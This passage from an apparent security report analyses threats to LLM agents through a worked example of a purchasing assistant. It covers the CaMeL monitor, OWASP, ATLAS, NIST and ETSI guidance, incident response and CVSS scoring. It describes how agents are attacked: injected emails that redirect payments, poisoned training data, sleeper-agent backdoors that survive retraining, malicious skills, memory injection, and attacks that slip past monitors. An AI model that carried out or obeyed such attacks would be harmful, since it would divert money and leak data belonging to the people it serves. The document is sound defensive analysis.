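CaMeL protected vulnerable models such as GPT-4.1 almost as well as strong ones, which supports the claim that its security doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But most tests of outside controls used standard attacks, and attacks aimed at what a plan leaves open, such as fake cookie banners, often worked. The guarantees cover only the actions and data flows that the policy describes, and they hold only if the monitor has no bugs.

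The two approaches can work together. A more robust model would produce fewer bad requests, and a monitor would limit the damage from the rest. CaMeL's drawbacks also seem to shrink as models get better at planning. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission can't make a previously blocked action possible, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack may make it more vulnerable to another. Success rates don't capture this advantage of outside controls.

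## How should a threat model be written for such a system?

A threat model is a written analysis that helps people decide which of the limits a monitor can place on an agent matter most. It lists the assets worth protecting, the attackers who might want them, and the entry points where those attackers can supply text, data or software. It also marks the trust boundaries, where material from a less trusted party reaches a more trusted component, and describes the consequences of a successful attack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* defines a vulnerability as a weakness, a threat as a harmful event that the weakness makes possible, and risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact.

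### A purchasing assistant

Suppose a manufacturer builds an assistant for its purchasing department by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it on five years of the company's orders, invoices and emails. The assistant has one third-party skill, for comparing quotes. It reads suppliers' emails, saves notes for later sessions, updates supplier records, places orders, and pays invoices of up to $5,000 without approval.

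The assets are the company's money, its confidential prices, its supplier records and its ability to choose the best offer. Possible attackers include strangers who send email, dishonest suppliers, the publishers of the model and the skill, and employees who can edit the records. One attacker may have several entry points. For example, a long-standing supplier wrote part of the fine-tuning data as well as emails the assistant reads today.

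The main trust boundaries are the points where outside text enters the context window, where the assistant saves a note, and where its requests reach the payment system. An attacker who wants the assistant to pay them has to get past the payment boundary, whichever entry point they used.

| Part | Check on form | Attack that passes it | Remaining control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
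| Training data | Hashes, duplicate removal, format checks | Genuine orders that a bribed buyer steered to one supplier | Record sources and test the fine-tuned model for favouritism | Partial: direct questions exposed simple poisoning in one study but often missed a version with a trigger |
| Model file | Safe file format, valid signature | A backdoor added before the publisher signed the file | Scan and test the exact file in use | Weak for unknown triggers: Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, all with the same backdoor |
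| Skill | Malware scan, pinned version | Written guidance that presents a leak as routine record-keeping | Review its purpose and run it without network or payment access | Mixed: isolation blocks whatever access it removes, but not biased advice |
| Incoming text | Removal of hidden text and forged role markers | A well-written notice that a supplier has changed banks | Keep emails away from the model that plans actions, and confirm new accounts by phone | Strong against planted commands: none of 629 attacks beat CaMeL in one test. That test did not cover phone checks |
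| Actions | Payment limit, approved payee | A false invoice from an approved supplier | Match invoices to orders and deliveries, with a person approving exceptions | Limited: the attacks that beat Randori changed payments the user had requested, and approvers' error rates are unknown |

The company could test for favouritism by giving the model two quotes that are identical except for the suppliers' names, then swapping the names. If the model picks the same supplier both times, someone should find out why. The records may show that one supplier delivers late, which would be a good reason to prefer the other.

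The phone check is an ordinary defence against invoice fraud. It works only if the employee calls a number the company already had, because an attacker can put a false number in the email.

Chu claims to prove that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another layer. Even if the proof is correct, a control can reduce harm from an attack it doesn't detect. A payment limit can't detect a backdoor in the model, but it caps each payment the backdoor can trigger.

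### How two modest weaknesses combine

Suppose the assistant can change a supplier's bank details after reading an email, and the payment system accepts any account in the supplier records. Together, these weaknesses let an attacker replace a supplier's account number by email and receive the supplier's next payment. A reviewer who assessed them separately might consider each one minor, because changing a record doesn't move money and the payment rule appears to restrict payments to known suppliers.

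For illustration, assume that 2% of false notices lead the assistant to change a record, and that half of those changes go unnoticed until the next payment:

```
One false notice:    0.02 × 0.5 = 1%
Fifty suppliers:     1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%
```

The second line gives the chance of diverting at least one payment if the attacker impersonates 50 suppliers and the attempts are independent. Training the model to reject more false notices would lower the 2%. A better solution is to keep account numbers in a separate register that only an employee can change, after checking by phone. The assistant could still accept a false notice as genuine, but that would no longer affect where the money goes.

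### Ranking the risks

The company can't estimate the likelihood of an attack very precisely, because published success rates vary greatly with the model, the task and the attacker's effort. But it does know what it has allowed the assistant to do, so the ranking can start with those permissions.

| Rank | What the assistant can do | Worst result | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay invoices | Money goes to an attacker | Often not |
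| 2 | Email outsiders | Competitors learn confidential prices | No |
| 3 | Change records and notes | Later decisions rely on false information | Yes, if it can trace the changes |
| 4 | Place orders | Unwanted goods arrive | Usually, before delivery |
| 5 | Recommend a supplier | The company overpays, perhaps for years | Only for future purchases |

The ranking depends on how the parts are connected. If the system has no separate register, changing records belongs at the top, because a changed record can redirect payments.

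A limit on each payment also doesn't limit the total loss. If the assistant can make 20 payments a day and nobody notices for three days, the company could lose

$5,000 × 20 × 3 = $300,000

A daily cap of $10,000 would reduce this to $30,000, whatever caused the payments.

### What the OWASP lists recommend

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, released a new Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Prompt injection is still first, and excessive agency has risen from sixth to third. Supply-chain risks and poisoning are fourth and fifth. The list is advisory.

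Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises designers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model can do and where its outputs can go. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), cleaning the input remains a listed measure but has a lower priority.

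OWASP attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy. The purchasing assistant could have all three problems. It doesn't need a payment tool to compare quotes, its payment account may be able to pay anyone, and it pays smaller invoices without approval.

Expert votes determined 75% of the ranking, and data on 6,639 incidents determined the rest. Prompt injection would not have made the list on incident count alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims didn't notice attacks or didn't know what had caused them.

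Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that voters ranked it near the bottom while the incident data put it near the top. OWASP recommends verifying a model's claims before acting on them. That would help the purchasing assistant whether a wrong account number came from an attacker or from the model's own mistake.

Mend.io explains that this list covers a model as a component of an application. Once the model can use tools and carry information between sessions, developers should use OWASP's separate list for agents. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* dates that list to December 9, 2025. The agent list's categories include goal hijacking, supply-chain vulnerabilities and memory poisoning. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes the list's principle of "least agency", or giving an agent only the autonomy its task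 requires.

The OWASP categories are broad. LatticeFlow AI defines goal hijacking to include prompt injection, malicious files, deceptive tool outputs and poisoned outside data, which correspond to several rows of the purchasing assistant's table. Chu criticises classifications by type of attack because they don't show a designer where to put each control. A company can use the OWASP categories to check for missing threats, but it still needs to trace each threat through its own system.

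### MITRE ATLAS and NIST

ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies and possible mitigations. It is a reference and imposes no requirements. Its mitigations include cleaning training data and placing guardrails around a model, so filtering has a role. However, a mitigation listed in ATLAS may not stop a particular attack.

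NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is also a reference rather than a set of rules. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and discusses mitigations and their limits. Cisco, whose director of AI and security co-wrote the report, summarises its mitigations for indirect prompt injection as training with human feedback, filtering inputs, using a language model as a moderator, and examining the model's internal processing. All four depend on recognising or resisting hostile text, so a company that used only this summary would miss the need to limit payments.

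### What ETSI requires

The European standards body ETSI goes further by setting requirements in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a European Standard (EN 304 223) from December 2025. It succeeded a technical specification from April, TS 104 223, and kept the same 13 principles. "Shall" marks a requirement for any organisation that claims to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. The table applies some of its provisions to the purchasing assistant.

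| Part | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Analyse threats, and address new risks when settings change | Review it regularly and cover AI-specific attacks |
| Training data | Check and clean data, and document the origin of public data | Record each source's address and the collection time |
| Model file | Developers publish hashes, and users repeat evaluations of released models | Use independent security testers |
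| Skill or other outside component | Assess its AI-specific risks, and justify using it if it is poorly documented or secured | Ensure that outside providers follow the standard |
| Incoming text | Apply checks and cleaning to inputs, and tell users about threats that developers can't resolve | Describe those threats in detail, with advice on handling them |
| Actions | Grant only the permissions needed | Build in human oversight |
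| Recovery | Create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Be able to restore a known good state |

ETSI comes closest to assuming that a filter can remove an attack when it requires inputs to be cleaned, because it defines cleaning to include removing malicious content. No filter can reliably remove the false bank notice. But ETSI acknowledges that more risk will remain in AI systems despite controls, and that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

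The standard's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a distinctive risk of AI, but the provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning and two privacy attacks as its examples. A company that covered only those examples would miss indirect prompt injection, the most obvious way to attack an assistant that reads email.

### Responding to an incident

If an employee discovers that the assistant has paid an attacker, the company should first disable the assistant's payment and email tools, cancel any exposed credentials and contact the bank. It should also copy the logs, notes and supplier records before changing them, because they may be the only evidence of what the assistant read.

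The company could then add the attacker's wording to a filter, but a reworded notice might still work. Mend.io recommends that engineers test a repair by checking whether the vulnerable path still exists, rather than whether the original attack now fails. In this case, the repair is complete when no email can change a payment account without a phone check.

If the cause is a poisoned model, the company has to decide whether to replace or retrain it. Further training of the same weights may not remove a backdoor, as the sleeper-agent experiments showed. If the poison came from the company's fine-tuning data, engineers can return to the original model and fine-tune it again without the suspect records. To do this, they need the original weights, the training settings and a record of which data each version used. If the original model is suspect, they need a different model, preferably one that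 doesn't derive from the same weights.

Stored notes can keep an attack active after both the email and the model are gone. Hostile memories may also be easy to plant, since Chu cites the MINJA attack, which used only ordinary queries and succeeded in 98.2% of its attempts to inject memories.

Restoring yesterday's backup won't help if the assistant saved the false note last month. An older backup may predate the attack, but it will also erase weeks of legitimate notes. A traceable rollback avoids this by recording what each change came from:

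```
email 17 → note 42 → supplier record 8 → payment 103
         → note 43 → recommendation 61
```

Once investigators identify email 17 as hostile, they can withdraw both notes, restore the supplier record and review the recommendation. They can't reverse the payment this way, but they can see from the trace that it needs investigating.

The trace should link each note to everything in the context window when the assistant saved it, because a model can't reliably report which text influenced the note. This will flag some harmless notes, which an employee can review and restore. The company also needs to trace copies, because deleting a note from the assistant's memory won't remove it from a spreadsheet or another agent's memory.

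### Vulnerability numbers and severity scores

Security teams often track flaws by CVE number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. The software's vendor or another authorised organisation assigns the number. A CVE entry normally describes a flaw in an identifiable product, so that users can check whether their version is affected and whether a fix exists.

EchoLeak fits this system reasonably well, because Copilot is a specific product and Microsoft could close the route through which data left it. Language models' general tendency to follow planted instructions fits less well, because it affects many products to different degrees and no single update removes it. CWE, a companion catalogue of weakness types, lists this tendency as "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The name follows the pattern for older injection flaws and implies that developers could neutralise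 the input, which they can't reliably do when the attack is an ordinary sentence.

A severity score, usually from a system called CVSS, combines how easily someone can exploit a flaw with how much harm it can cause. Under CVSS version 3.1, a difference in assumptions could account for EchoLeak's two scores, 7.5 and 9.3:

```
Confidential data leaks from one component:
  3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, rounded up to 7.5

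Harm crosses into another component, and the
attacker can also make limited changes:
  1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.30, or 9.3
```

In each sum, the first number measures impact and the second measures ease of attack. Both calculations assume that the attack needs no user participation, but EchoLeak worked only after an employee asked Copilot a question. If a scorer counted that question as user participation, the ease-of-attack number would fall to 2.84 and the higher score to 8.2.

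The base score also doesn't include an attack's success rate. CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity only as low or high, so it can't distinguish a planted instruction that works in 2% of attempts from one that works in 60%. The base score describes the product rather than each customer's use of it, but the same flaw is more serious in the purchasing assistant than in a copy that can only draft emails. Customers can adjust a CVSS score for their own circumstances, but they first need a threat model to work out the consequences.

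Some problems in the purchasing assistant would probably never receive a vulnerability number. The link between email and payments is a mistake in one company's private system, so no other customer needs to identify it. A deliberately malicious skill has no honest publisher to fix it, and marketplaces can respond more directly by removing it and sharing its hash. The company therefore needs its own register of such problems, listing the affected permissions and the test that showed each path was closed.
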